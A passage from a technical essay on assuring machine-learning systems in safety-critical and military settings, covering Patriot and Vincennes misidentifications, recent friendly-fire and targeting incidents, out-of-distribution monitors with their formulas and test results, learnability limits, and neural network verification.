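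The Army has since changed its procedures. According to Brookings, crews may engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, while they typically engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles automatically. This protects an aircraft only if the computer recognises it as one. In 2003 the computer labelled one aircraft an anti-radiation missile and the other a ballistic missile, so the new rule would have protected neither. The retraining that Hawley describes addresses misclassification more directly, because it teaches crews to question the computer's label.

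The trouble arose partly because Patriot's automatic mode came from a different domain. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that its logic was adapted from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more cluttered and it is more often unclear what an object is. Hawley had warned in 1992 against relying on the automatic mode in this lower airspace.

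Engineers can't simply narrow a signature until no friendly aircraft meets it, because a missile defence that wrongly rejects a real missile leaves people undefended. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud missile that struck an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, killing 28 soldiers. *Machine Failing* traces the failure to a timing error that grew as the computer ran without a restart. Specialists knew of the error and had written a fix, but they gave it low priority because they doubted that crews would leave the computer running for so long. Hours since the last restart would have been an easy signature to check.

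### Iran Air 655 and a correct reading

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. *Machine Failing* relates that, according to the official investigation, the ship's Aegis system supplied accurate data showing that the aircraft was climbing, as an airliner would. The crew nevertheless reported that it was descending towards them.

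Investigators at the time attributed this mainly to stress and the crew's expectation of an attack. Later explanations give more weight to the equipment. The Aegis display didn't show rate of climb, so operators had to compare altitudes from different moments in their heads or on paper. A systems engineer at the manufacturer, RCA, had argued unsuccessfully for a rate-of-climb indicator in the 1970s. Someone may also have mistaken the decreasing distance to the aircraft for decreasing altitude.

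Alternatively, the computer may have changed the airliner's track number during the encounter and given the old number to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. A crew member who asked about the old number would then have received the Navy aircraft's altitude. If so, it is hard to call the mistake purely human, even though every reading was accurate.

The three shootdowns need different remedies. For the Tornado, the radar tracked the aircraft correctly but the rule for classifying it was too loose, so better radar would not have helped. For the F/A-18, the track was false, and only evidence from a different source could have exposed it. On the Vincennes, the ship's computer had the right altitude and the error arose between the computer and the captain, which shows that a checkable signature gives little protection if the result of the check has to pass through a confusing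 display and a frightened crew.

Such losses still happen. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the shootdown and a near miss. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that the Navy's investigation found a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

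### A learned recogniser that was confident and wrong

Learned models can recognise targets for which nobody could write a rule, but their failures are harder to notice. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports a test of an experimental target-recognition program, which Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described in 2021. The program first received data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Its accuracy on the second sensor's data was "maybe about 25 percent", while its stated confidence was 90%.

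If a model's confidence were reliable, answers given with 90% confidence would be right nine times in ten. In this test, roughly three in four were wrong. A designer can easily measure confidence and set a sharp threshold for it, but it comes from the model whose reliability is in question. A rule that allowed the program to act only above 80% confidence might have stopped very few errors here.

Simpson's account is weak evidence. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so it doesn't show which change caused the poor performance. It also doesn't give the number of trials or define accuracy. Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm. The usual fix is more data, but as Defense One points out, pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles from many angles are much harder to get than pictures of pedestrians.

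The viewing angle would have made a good signature. An aircraft's computer can calculate it from navigation data and the sensor's mounting, without using the model, and a simple rule could have rejected near-vertical views. The rule works only if someone lists viewing angle as a condition. Statistical detectors, which compare new inputs with the training data, are meant to catch changes that nobody listed.

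### What is known about the losses over Kuwait in 2026

Three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait just after 7 a.m. local time on 2 March 2026, during the American war with Iran. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) states that Kuwaiti air defences shot them down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely, and Kuwait acknowledged the incident.

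Early commentary pointed to a Patriot battery, which New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) called the general consensus. But the Wall Street Journal's sources blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter, and The War Zone found that account consistent with the damage to one of the aircraft. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* relays similar reports that a single fighter may have launched three missiles while responding to Iranian drones. In October, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) still listed the loss only as friendly fire, with no cause.

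New Lines asks whether all three transponders failed to reply or whether something went wrong on the receiving side. Three separate faults at once would be a remarkable coincidence. A shared cause seems more likely, such as wrong codes or an attacker who never sent a query, but no investigator has publicly confirmed one. The case isn't yet evidence for or against machines that act on signatures, and it may have little to do with automatic classification if a fighter pilot did fire the missiles.

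The same caution applies to the US F-16 that went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) quotes CENTCOM's preliminary finding of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft".

### The Minab school and an out-of-date location

A signature can also be read correctly but no longer indicate a valid target. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. More than 170 people died, most of them pupils, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. It cites a New York Times report that an unfinished US investigation had found the United States responsible.

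The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation into how this happened. The military reportedly relied on ageing target databases and missed a note saying that the site was a school. Map coordinates are measurable, sharply bounded and independent of any model, but they stay valid even if the reason for attacking the place disappears.

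The role of AI in the strike is disputed. US forces were using Palantir's targeting system, Maven, and critics blamed overreliance on it. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). By late November the Pentagon had not released its findings, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). If the reports about the database are right, a person working from the same entry could have made the same mistake. Software that helps people approve targets faster leaves them less time to notice a bad entry, but nobody has shown publicly that this happened at Minab.

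Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare each target with public services such as Google Maps and refer anomalies to a person. This would provide an independent check on what a place is used for, provided the public map is up to date. A simpler measure would be to give every target entry an expiry date, after which its coordinates would no longer count as a target until someone confirmed them again.

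### Missing totals

Patriot's use in 2003 is about the best case for estimating how often weapons of this kind pick the wrong target, because the Defense Science Board published some totals, although its full report is classified. Even in this case, the error rate depends almost entirely on the choice of denominator.

| What is counted | Errors | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagements, by Hawley's count | 2 | 11 | 18% |
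| Engagements, by the count in *Machine Failing* | 3 | 12 | 25% |
| Coalition sorties | 2 | About 41,000 | 1 in 20,500 |
| Possible sightings of friendly aircraft by Patriot units | 2 | "In the millions" | 1 in a million or less |

The count in *Machine Failing* includes the F-16 incident, in which a Patriot battery was hit rather than an aircraft. The other counts include only the two aircraft that Patriots shot down. All of the rates are correct. A pilot about to fly one sortie would care about the 1 in 20,500, while an officer deciding whether to trust the next "missile" on the screen would care about the 18%. The 18% is also very uncertain. If the 11 engagements were a random sample, which they weren't, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 2% to 52%.

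These figures differ because there were so few real targets. With nine missiles and 41,000 friendly sorties, keeping friendly aircraft to 1% of engagements would have required fewer than one mistake in about 450,000 sorties. In a war with 900 missiles and the same number of sorties, one mistake in 4,500 would have been enough. An error rate from one war therefore can't be applied to another, even for an identical weapon.

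Most other totals are missing. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* noted in 2003 that CENTCOM had not announced how many Patriot missiles its forces had fired. Close calls are even harder to count. Hawley mentions only anecdotal reports of them from the 1991 Gulf War, and *Machine Failing* describes pilots who dreaded Patriot-covered airspace because the radars locked on to them so often.

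For Iran in 2026, by contrast, there is a total but no matching count of mistakes. The White House gave a figure of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days and claimed that all of them were legitimate. Air Force Times, citing Politico, reported that CENTCOM's team for assessing civilian casualties had shrunk from ten people to one. The Tornado inquiry had the wreckage, the flight recorder and testimony from both armies because the dead were allies, and there may be no inquiry at all when a weapon kills other people by mistake.

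## Detecting that an input lies outside the domain

A simple rule can set limits on altitude or viewing angle, but it can't detect an unfamiliar style of runway. In cases like the runway, engineers use statistical monitors instead, so the second premise (that a test can recognise the domain while the system runs) depends on how well those monitors work.

### Three kinds of monitor

Dario and colleagues group monitors by the faults they target. A domain monitor checks whether the written conditions hold, usually by applying rules to sensor readings. For the runway detector, it compares the aircraft's position from satellite navigation and its attitude from inertial sensors with the six permitted ranges. Engineers can verify and certify rules like these. The monitor catches use in the wrong conditions, but it misses anything its readings don't record, such as a dirty lens.

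A distribution monitor checks whether an input resembles the training data, without running the model. It targets gaps in that data, such as a kind of light that the domain permits but the training images don't include. Haze or a new camera changes how a scene looks but not what is in it (a covariate shift), and simple statistics like average brightness may reveal this. A new kind of object changes the content (a semantic shift), and detecting that takes a method complex enough to interpret images. Because a distribution monitor doesn't measure how well the model performs, it raises alarms over harmless novelties and misses errors on ordinary-looking inputs.

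An error monitor checks a model's internal values or outputs for signs that the model is wrong. It can in principle catch failures on ordinary-looking inputs inside the domain, including pictures that an attacker has subtly altered. But it depends on the model it checks, so whatever disrupts the model may disrupt the monitor too. Dario and colleagues note that most methods published as "out-of-distribution detection" are really error monitors, because they use the model's internal values or outputs. An alarm from one of these methods doesn't show whether the input was strange or the model made an error on a normal one.

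### How a monitor scores an input

Most statistical monitors reduce an input to a single number and compare it with a threshold. The tutorial *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) gives the general form of this rule. Developers often choose the threshold so that 95% of ordinary inputs pass.

The simplest scores use a classifier's logits, the numbers f₁ to f_K that it computes for its K classes before turning them into probabilities. Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), give the formulas for two of them. Maximum softmax probability is the probability that the model assigns to its favourite class:

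MSP(x) = max over k of exp(f_k) / (exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K)).

The energy score keeps the overall size of the logits as well:

E(x) = T × log(exp(f₁/T) + … + exp(f_K/T)),

where T is a positive constant called the temperature. A low value of either score triggers an alarm. Logits of 5, 1 and 0 give a maximum probability of 0.98, and so do logits of 10, 6 and 5, because only the differences matter. With T set to 1, the energy scores are 5.02 and 10.02. The energy score helps if familiar inputs tend to produce larger logits.

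Mahalanobis distance uses the features, the list of numbers z that the network computes just before the logits. Developers calculate the average features μ_c of each class in the training data, and a covariance matrix Σ that records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class average, in units of normal variation:

M(x) = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

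Suppose a detector raises an alarm when an input's score is high, and the score depends on two unrelated features with standard deviations of 1 and 10. Moving 3 units from the average along the first feature adds 9 to the score, while moving 3 units along the second adds only 0.09.

Box abstraction needs no probabilities. Developers run the model on the training data, record a vector of internal values v for each correct answer, and sort similar vectors into groups. In the basic version, each group g gets a box that runs from its lowest value to its highest in every coordinate. The monitor accepts a new vector if it fits inside at least one box:

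l_gi ≤ v_i ≤ u_gi for every coordinate i, for some group g.

A box that runs from 2 to 5 in the first coordinate and from 0 to 1 in the second contains (4, 0.5) but not (4, 3).

Researchers usually compare detection scores without choosing a threshold by reporting the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen input from outside the domain is scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen one from inside it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

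### The runway detector with all three monitors

Dario and colleagues tried one monitor of each kind on their runway detector, a small object-detection model called YOLOv5-n. The domain monitor checked the six ranges. The distribution monitor measured each picture's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied its pixels are) and quantity of edges, and rejected pictures with any value that was extreme compared with the training set. The error monitor was a box abstraction built from the detector's last layer.

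The test set had 2,212 synthetic pictures, each showing one of 79 runways that were not in the training data. The detector got a picture wrong if it missed the runway or drew any box whose overlap with the runway's true box was less than 70% of the area the two boxes covered together. The safety gain is the share of all pictures that the detector got wrong and the monitor rejected. The residual hazard is the share that the detector got wrong and the monitor let through, and the availability cost is the share that the detector got right but the monitor rejected.

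| Monitors in use | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Distribution | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Error | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| Domain and distribution | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% |
| Domain and error | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% |
| Distribution and error | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

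Together the monitors intercepted nearly half of the errors, and Dario and colleagues take the way the gains add up as evidence that the three kinds complement one another. But the monitors rejected 40.8% of the pictures, and rejecting that many at random would have given a safety gain of about 8.2%, not far below the monitors' 9.7%. The detector was still wrong on 17.7% of the pictures that passed all three monitors, compared with 20.2% of all pictures. Only the error monitor clearly beat chance on its own, since the detector was wrong on 38% of the pictures it rejected.

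The domain monitor's result casts the most doubt on the strategy of restricting inputs. The detector was wrong on 22% of pictures outside the six ranges and 20% of pictures inside them, a difference that could be due to chance. The boundary of this written domain therefore did little to predict where the detector failed. The monitor is still useful because it flags inputs that the test evidence doesn't cover, but it makes the system less available each time it rejects a correct answer.

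In a second test, Dario and colleagues corrupted the same pictures in five ways, each at three strengths. The domain monitor could not detect the corruptions because they did not change the position and attitude readings. The table gives some of the results for the other two monitors.

| Corruption and strength | Detector wrong | Distribution monitor: safety gain | Distribution monitor: availability cost | Error monitor: safety gain | Error monitor: availability cost |
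|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, heavy | 60.5% | 60.5% | 39.5% | 20.4% | 9.8% |
| Defocus blur, medium | 42.1% | 42.1% | 57.9% | 9.4% | 11.6% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6% | 6.0% | 13.4% | 6.2% | 10.8% |
| Fog, light | 24.2% | 8.9% | 31.1% | 5.0% | 7.6% |
| Fog, heavy | 29.3% | 28.1% | 66.6% | 8.0% | 9.0% |
| Noise, light | 31.9% | 31.9% | 67.9% | 3.9% | 11.4% |
| Noise, heavy | 81.6% | 81.6% | 18.4% | 4.7% | 8.5% |

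The distribution monitor caught every error that noise caused, but only by rejecting almost every picture. With light noise, it rejected 99.8% of the pictures, including the two-thirds that the detector got right. Dario and colleagues find this acceptable because such corruptions are rare, and a pilot might well prefer no runway detector to one with a faulty camera. Frosted blur is more worrying. At medium strength, it nearly doubled the detector's errors, yet the monitor rejected 19.4% of the pictures, about the same as the 19.1% it rejected when they were clean. Frosted blur at that strength evidently changes the four measured properties too little for the monitor to detect.

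Under heavy noise, the error monitor did worse than chance, rejecting 46% of the detector's correct answers and only 6% of its wrong ones. A likely reason is that the monitor examines the values behind each detection, and noise often causes the detector to produce no detection at all.

Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors that reject so many good pictures are not ready for safety-critical use. They chose a simple distribution monitor to illustrate the principle, so better ones may exist.

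In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues (2026) built a more elaborate error monitor for a model that locates the corners of a runway. In its guidance, the European aviation safety agency asks for monitoring of a model's inputs, its outputs and its internal representation of the situation, but there was no established method for monitoring the third. Valentin and colleagues broke the model's internal values down into 512 recurring patterns. They called a pattern "contentful" if it appeared about equally often in images from all four sources, and "stylistic" if it was concentrated in one or two. Contentful patterns, such as runway edges and threshold markings, carried about 82% of the weight in the model's answers. The monitor checked whether enough of the useful patterns were present.

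The monitor reached an AUROC of 0.96 using only 34 of the patterns, but the test was artificial. The out-of-domain pictures were crops of the same scenes with all four runway corners out of view, so the monitor learned to tell pictures that show the runway from pictures that don't. A landing system needs that check, but it is easier than recognising when the model is about to misplace a visible runway. The monitor was also trained on the same kind of out-of-domain picture used in the test, which is seldom possible in operation.

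### The cat, the dog and the missing information

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better scores may not help a monitor built on an ordinary classifier if the classifier never learned the features that distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. They trained a network to sort pictures into airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the three familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

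A network trained to separate cats from airplanes and trucks can rely on features that dogs share, presumably something like fur or legs. People easily tell cats from dogs, but the network's training did not reward it for learning how they differ, and the dogs' features almost exactly overlapped with the cats'. Mahalanobis distance measures whether an input's features are unusual, so it could not reliably flag the dogs as outside the domain.

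Scores based on logits have a different problem. They measure the model's uncertainty about which of its labels to choose, and this can be high for ordinary inputs, such as a photograph of several objects that may fit several labels. When Li and colleagues tested how well these scores separate such photographs in the standard ImageNet collection from pictures of unfamiliar objects, the AUROC was only about 0.6. Models can also give confident answers on unfamiliar inputs. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary pictures, 14 ImageNet models accepted on average more than 60% of pictures from outside the domain.

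The same thing happened with text. A model that judges whether one sentence follows from another was 96.3% accurate on its own data, and the monitors accepted more than 92% of the examples from each of two other datasets. One of these, SNLI, has the same task with sentences from a different source, so the model may still answer correctly and accepting the examples may do little harm.

To find out how much a better score could help, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on features from pictures both inside and outside the domain. Even with examples of both, it couldn't fully separate the harder sets, which suggests that the features lacked the necessary information. Where the features did contain it, a monitor had no way to identify which ones to use. Selecting the most useful features raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average, but features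 that helped detect one kind of outside picture made others harder to detect.

The obvious remedies each run into trouble:

- Larger models learn more features, but slowly. With the largest model that Li and colleagues tested, a version of DINOv2 pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier that had seen both kinds of picture still fell more than 5% short of perfect separation on a hard test.
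- Measuring the model's uncertainty about its own parameters works less well as training data grows. That uncertainty shrinks towards zero, while outside inputs remain as different as before.
- Adding a class for "anything else" works if the examples in it resemble what turns up later. A model that learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", correctly rejected bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice.
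- Training a model to be unsure about a broad set of outside pictures improved most detection results. It also cut accuracy by more than 10% on altered pictures of familiar objects, which the model should have handled.

Another possibility is to drop the classifier and model the inputs themselves. A generative model estimates p_in(x), how probable an input x is among ordinary inputs, and a monitor can then flag the improbable ones. But the chance that x came from outside also depends on how probable it is there:

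P(outside | x) = π p_out(x) / (π p_out(x) + (1 − π) p_in(x)),

where π is the share of inputs that come from outside. Nobody knows p_out in advance. (For text, researchers sometimes use a second language model as a stand-in.)

Li and colleagues use an example with single-number inputs to show that making a generative model more accurate can make it a worse monitor. Ordinary inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and outside inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the ordinary inputs flags numbers far from 0 in either direction and has an AUROC of about 0.86. A very inaccurate model, centred far below 0, flags the largest numbers and reaches 0.92, the best possible.

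Real generative models can fail more severely. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes research showing that they sometimes assign higher probability to unfamiliar data than to their training data, perhaps because they rely on simple background statistics. One comparison used an image generator trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles to distinguish such photographs from pictures of house numbers. Its likelihoods gave an AUROC of 0.091, meaning that a house-number picture received a higher likelihood than an animal or vehicle photograph about 91% of the time.

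### Replies from larger models and cleaner tests

That comparison comes from Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), who are much more optimistic about other methods in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*. They took features from DINOv3, a general image model, rather than from a classifier trained on a few classes. They fitted a single mean and covariance to the features of ordinary inputs, without class labels, and used Mahalanobis distance to detect unusual ones. With the largest of three versions, the AUROC averaged 0.991 over six standard tests. This partly answers the objection, since pretraining on a great variety of pictures does encourage a model to learn how cats differ from dogs.

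On two harder tests, the largest version scored 0.865 and 0.908, compared with 0.714 and 0.700 for the smallest. Even at 0.865, the model rates a picture from outside the domain as more ordinary than one from inside it in about one comparison in seven. Larger language models also did better. On a set of user requests, some of them unrelated to the tasks that the system supports, the AUROC rose from 0.856 with a model of 0.6 billion parameters to 0.903 with one of 4 billion. A more complicated score that Barkley and colleagues developed did about as well as Mahalanobis distance once the models were large, and it added only 5.4 milliseconds per request, too little to make speed an obstacle.

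Some apparent failures are caused by errors in the tests. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, examined a monitor for scanned documents that had an AUROC of 0.326, well below chance. The test treated memos as outside the domain, although both the model's training data and the monitor's own data included them, so the monitor had correctly scored them as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the models, the AUROC rose to 0.911. A check of 24 standard pairs of test sets found a sign of this mistake in only one other pair, which is hard for legitimate reasons.

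The cleaner tests also support Li and colleagues. Across 19 corrected settings, a classifier that had seen labelled outside examples separated outside inputs from ordinary ones with AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00, and no monitor limited to ordinary data matched it. On newsgroup posts about Macintosh hardware, every such monitor scored between 0.51 and 0.60, while the classifier reached 0.88. The inputs contained information that distinguished them from ordinary data, but the monitors did not identify it from ordinary data alone.

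### When detection can be learned at all

Fang and colleagues studied the general form of this problem, in which a monitor learns only from ordinary inputs but must detect outside inputs that could follow many different distributions. They call detection learnable over a set of possible situations if some algorithm's error approaches the best achievable in each of them as the training data grow.

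One obstacle is overlap, where the same input could come from inside or outside. In thin mist, for example, a picture might have been taken just above the visibility limit or just below it. Let R_in be the share of ordinary inputs that a rule wrongly rejects, R_out the share of outside inputs that it wrongly accepts, and α the weight given to outside inputs. The combined error is

R_α = (1 − α) R_in + α R_out.

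The algorithm has to settle on a rule without knowing α, because it never receives an outside example. For any fixed rule, R_α is a straight line in α, so the algorithm can match the best achievable error everywhere only if that is a straight line too:

min R_α = (1 − α) min R_in + α min R_out.

Accepting every input makes R_in zero, and rejecting every input makes R_out zero, so the right-hand side is zero. When the in-domain and out-of-domain distributions overlap, no single rule can make both R_in and R_out zero. The left-hand side is then above zero for any α between 0 and 1, so the condition fails and detection is not learnable.

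Even when ordinary and outside inputs don't overlap, the standard neural networks that Fang and colleagues studied can learn detection in every such situation only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of possible digital pictures is finite, but it can have millions of digits, so the theorem is little practical help. Detection is more promising if outside inputs are always some minimum distance from ordinary ones, as when both the subject and the style of the pictures are clearly different. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), a later article by the same group, proves similar limits for AUROC and again advises against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

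Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reply that these results are too pessimistic to explain why detectors often do reasonably well in practice. They distinguish two standards. Under the stricter one, developers can state in advance how many examples are enough for a given accuracy. Under the looser one, the algorithm always finishes with an accurate rule, but the number of examples it needs depends on circumstances the developers don't know.

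| What one may assume | Learnable by the looser standard | Learnable by the stricter standard |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| A minimum gap between ordinary and outside inputs | Yes | Yes, if the ordinary inputs lie within a region of limited size |
| No overlap, and a sufficiently smooth density for either kind of input | Yes | Yes, under the same limit on size |
| No overlap, and ordinary inputs that fill a region without dents | No, with two or more dimensions | No |
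| The same, with ordinary inputs spread continuously over the region | Yes | No |

The "No" in the first row disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues, so not all of the reply's results are optimistic. The stricter standard matters more for a safety argument, because engineers have to decide how much data is enough before the system goes into service. They would also have to show that one of the favourable assumptions holds. A minimum gap between runways and house numbers is plausible, but fog thickens gradually and leaves no gap at the visibility limit. A domain monitor that measures visibility directly avoids these problems because it applies a written rule instead of a learned one.

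### Rare exits and false alarms

Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms when domain exits are rare. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 inputs are exits, and a monitor detects 95% of them and raises a false alarm on 5% of the rest. It gives 95 true alarms, misses 5 exits and gives 4,995 false alarms. Fewer than 2% of its alarms are real. In general, if π is the share of exits, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate,

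P(exit | alarm) = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

The AUROC doesn't show this, because it doesn't depend on how rare exits are. If the scores of ordinary and outside inputs follow bell curves of equal width, the monitor in this example has an AUROC of 0.99, about the average Barkley and colleagues reached on their easier tests. Under the same assumption, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.865 would detect only about 47% of exits at a 5% false alarm rate.

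*Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) recommends measures based on precision and recall when outside inputs are rare. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are actually outside the domain, and recall is the share of outside inputs that are flagged. The language model that scored 0.903 for AUROC on user requests scored 0.683 on a measure that combines precision and recall.

Developers can move the threshold to get fewer false alarms, but the monitor then misses more exits. With the bell curves from the example, a threshold at which half of the alarms are real gives about 50 false alarms per 100,000 inputs and catches only 50 of the 100 exits. A monitor could also wait for several alarms in a row, which would remove false alarms caused by random fluctuation. Waiting wouldn't help with a runway whose surroundings are unusual but harmless, because they look unusual in every picture of the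 approach.

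## Verifying behaviour inside the domain

Even with perfect monitors, a system can fail inside its domain, as the runway detector did on 20% of the pictures that fell within all six ranges. The third premise is that engineers can verify the system's behaviour there. They can try to prove that it meets a requirement for every input in a stated region, or test it on a random sample and work out how often it might still fail.

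### Proof over a box of inputs

A proof about a neural network needs an input region and an output property. The region is usually a box, which gives each input a lowest and a highest permitted value. The property is a condition that the outputs must meet for every input in the region. For a braking controller, the property might be that it always brakes when an obstacle is less than 10 metres ahead. A program called a verifier then proves the property, finds a counterexample (an input in the region for which the property fails), or runs out of time.

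Even a small box contains far too many inputs to try one by one, so verifiers work from the network's structure. Many networks consist mainly of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each one computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If the sum is positive, the unit is on and outputs the sum unchanged. Otherwise it is off and outputs 0. For any one pattern of on and off units, such a network is a linear formula, and its largest value over a box is easy to find. Verification is difficult because the pattern changes from one input to another.

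Take a network with two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and two ReLUs whose outputs it adds together:

h₁ = max(0, a − b)

h₂ = max(0, b − a)

y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose the property is that y never exceeds 1.5. The verifier starts with simple bounds. The difference a − b lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1. Their sum is therefore at most 2, which doesn't prove the property. The bound is too loose because it allows both units to reach 1 at once, which can't happen.

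The verifier therefore splits the problem into cases:

- If a is greater than b, only the first unit is on, and y = a − b, which is at most 1.
- If b is greater than a, only the second unit is on, and y = b − a, which is also at most 1.
- If a and b are equal, both units output 0, and y = 0.

Every input in the box gives a y of at most 1, so the property holds. If the property had been that y never exceeds 0.9, the first case would have produced a counterexample, a = 1 and b = 0.

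Restricting the inputs can make the proof easier. Suppose the domain limits a to between 0.6 and 1 and b to between 0 and 0.5. Then a − b is at least 0.1, so the first unit is always on and the second is always off. The simple bounds now prove that y is at most 1 without any splitting.

In a larger network, many units stay undecided, and each can double the number of cases. A network with 300 ReLUs has 2^300 possible patterns, a number with 91 digits. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this exponential growth as the limit on the approach.

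### The aircraft collision-avoidance networks

The standard test case for neural network verification is ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its prototype used 45 small neural networks, each with 300 hidden units. Each network has five inputs that describe the state of the two aircraft and five outputs, one for each possible piece of advice. Because the inputs are physical quantities, an engineer can define a box (a range for each input) that corresponds to a recognisable situation. For example, the box could cover cases where another aircraft is close by on the left, and the property could require that the network never advise a turn towards it.

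*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a verifier that could handle these networks, which were about ten times larger than those earlier techniques could verify. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that the method lets a unit's input and output be temporarily inconsistent and fixes the inconsistencies as it goes. It splits a unit into its on and off cases only when necessary, and often no split is needed. The proofs still took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

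Verifiers are much faster now. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) compare 13 tools on the same problems and equally priced hardware. The 186 ACAS Xu problems come from ten properties, four applied to all 45 networks and six to a single network each. Three tools settled every problem within the 116-second limit, often in two or three seconds. They proved that the property held in 139 problems and found counterexamples in the other 47.

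The 47 failures are useful because each comes with a specific situation that engineers can examine. The 139 proofs cover every input in their boxes, which testing could not do. But they establish only the ten properties, which cover only part of the range in which the aircraft fly. The proofs also concern only the advice at a single moment, whereas a collision depends on how both aircraft move over time.

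Another set of problems in the competition is closer to what the third premise requires. These are small control tasks with two to six inputs, and each network includes a model of how the controlled system moves. The verifier has to show that a safety condition holds throughout the permitted range of states, and that a system that starts safe stays safe. The best tools settled all 12 problems, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six. Engineers can verify the behaviour of a system this small across the whole domain, provided the model of its movement is accurate.

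### Why proofs about images stay close to one image

The competition also includes much larger networks. The table gives some results for the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, which uses graphics processors to calculate bounds and splits the problem only where the bounds are too loose.

| Problem set | Inputs that vary | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Control tasks, whole range of states | 2 to 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
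| Image classifier with 138 million parameters (VGGNet16) | 1 to 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small object detector (YOLO) | 8,112 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Indoor objects, slight camera movement | 5,376 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Small vision transformers | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 2,700 to 12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The image problems are much narrower than the collision avoidance ones, so these results don't show that verifiers handle images nearly as well. The verifier starts from one picture and lets each pixel become slightly lighter or darker, by 1 part in 255 for the vision transformers. It then tries to prove that the network's answer stays the same. This property, called local robustness, covers only images almost identical to the starting picture.

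Engineers would like to prove a property of all pictures of runways on clear days, but nobody can write that set as a box, which gives each pixel a fixed range of values. A given pixel may show dark tarmac in one picture and white paint in another, so its range has to include both. The box therefore also contains pictures that mix the two scenes pixel by pixel, along with a vast amount of noise. The property would fail on these, but engineers would learn nothing about real runways from the failure. They have no more exact description to use instead, because nobody can define a runway in pixels.

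Nobody could cover the domain with small boxes either. Each camera-movement problem lets the camera shift by about 0.00001 metres in either direction, so covering one metre of movement along one line would take 50,000 proofs. The runway detector's domain extends for more than five kilometres along the approach and has five other dimensions. Proofs covering all of it would still apply to only one runway in one kind of light.

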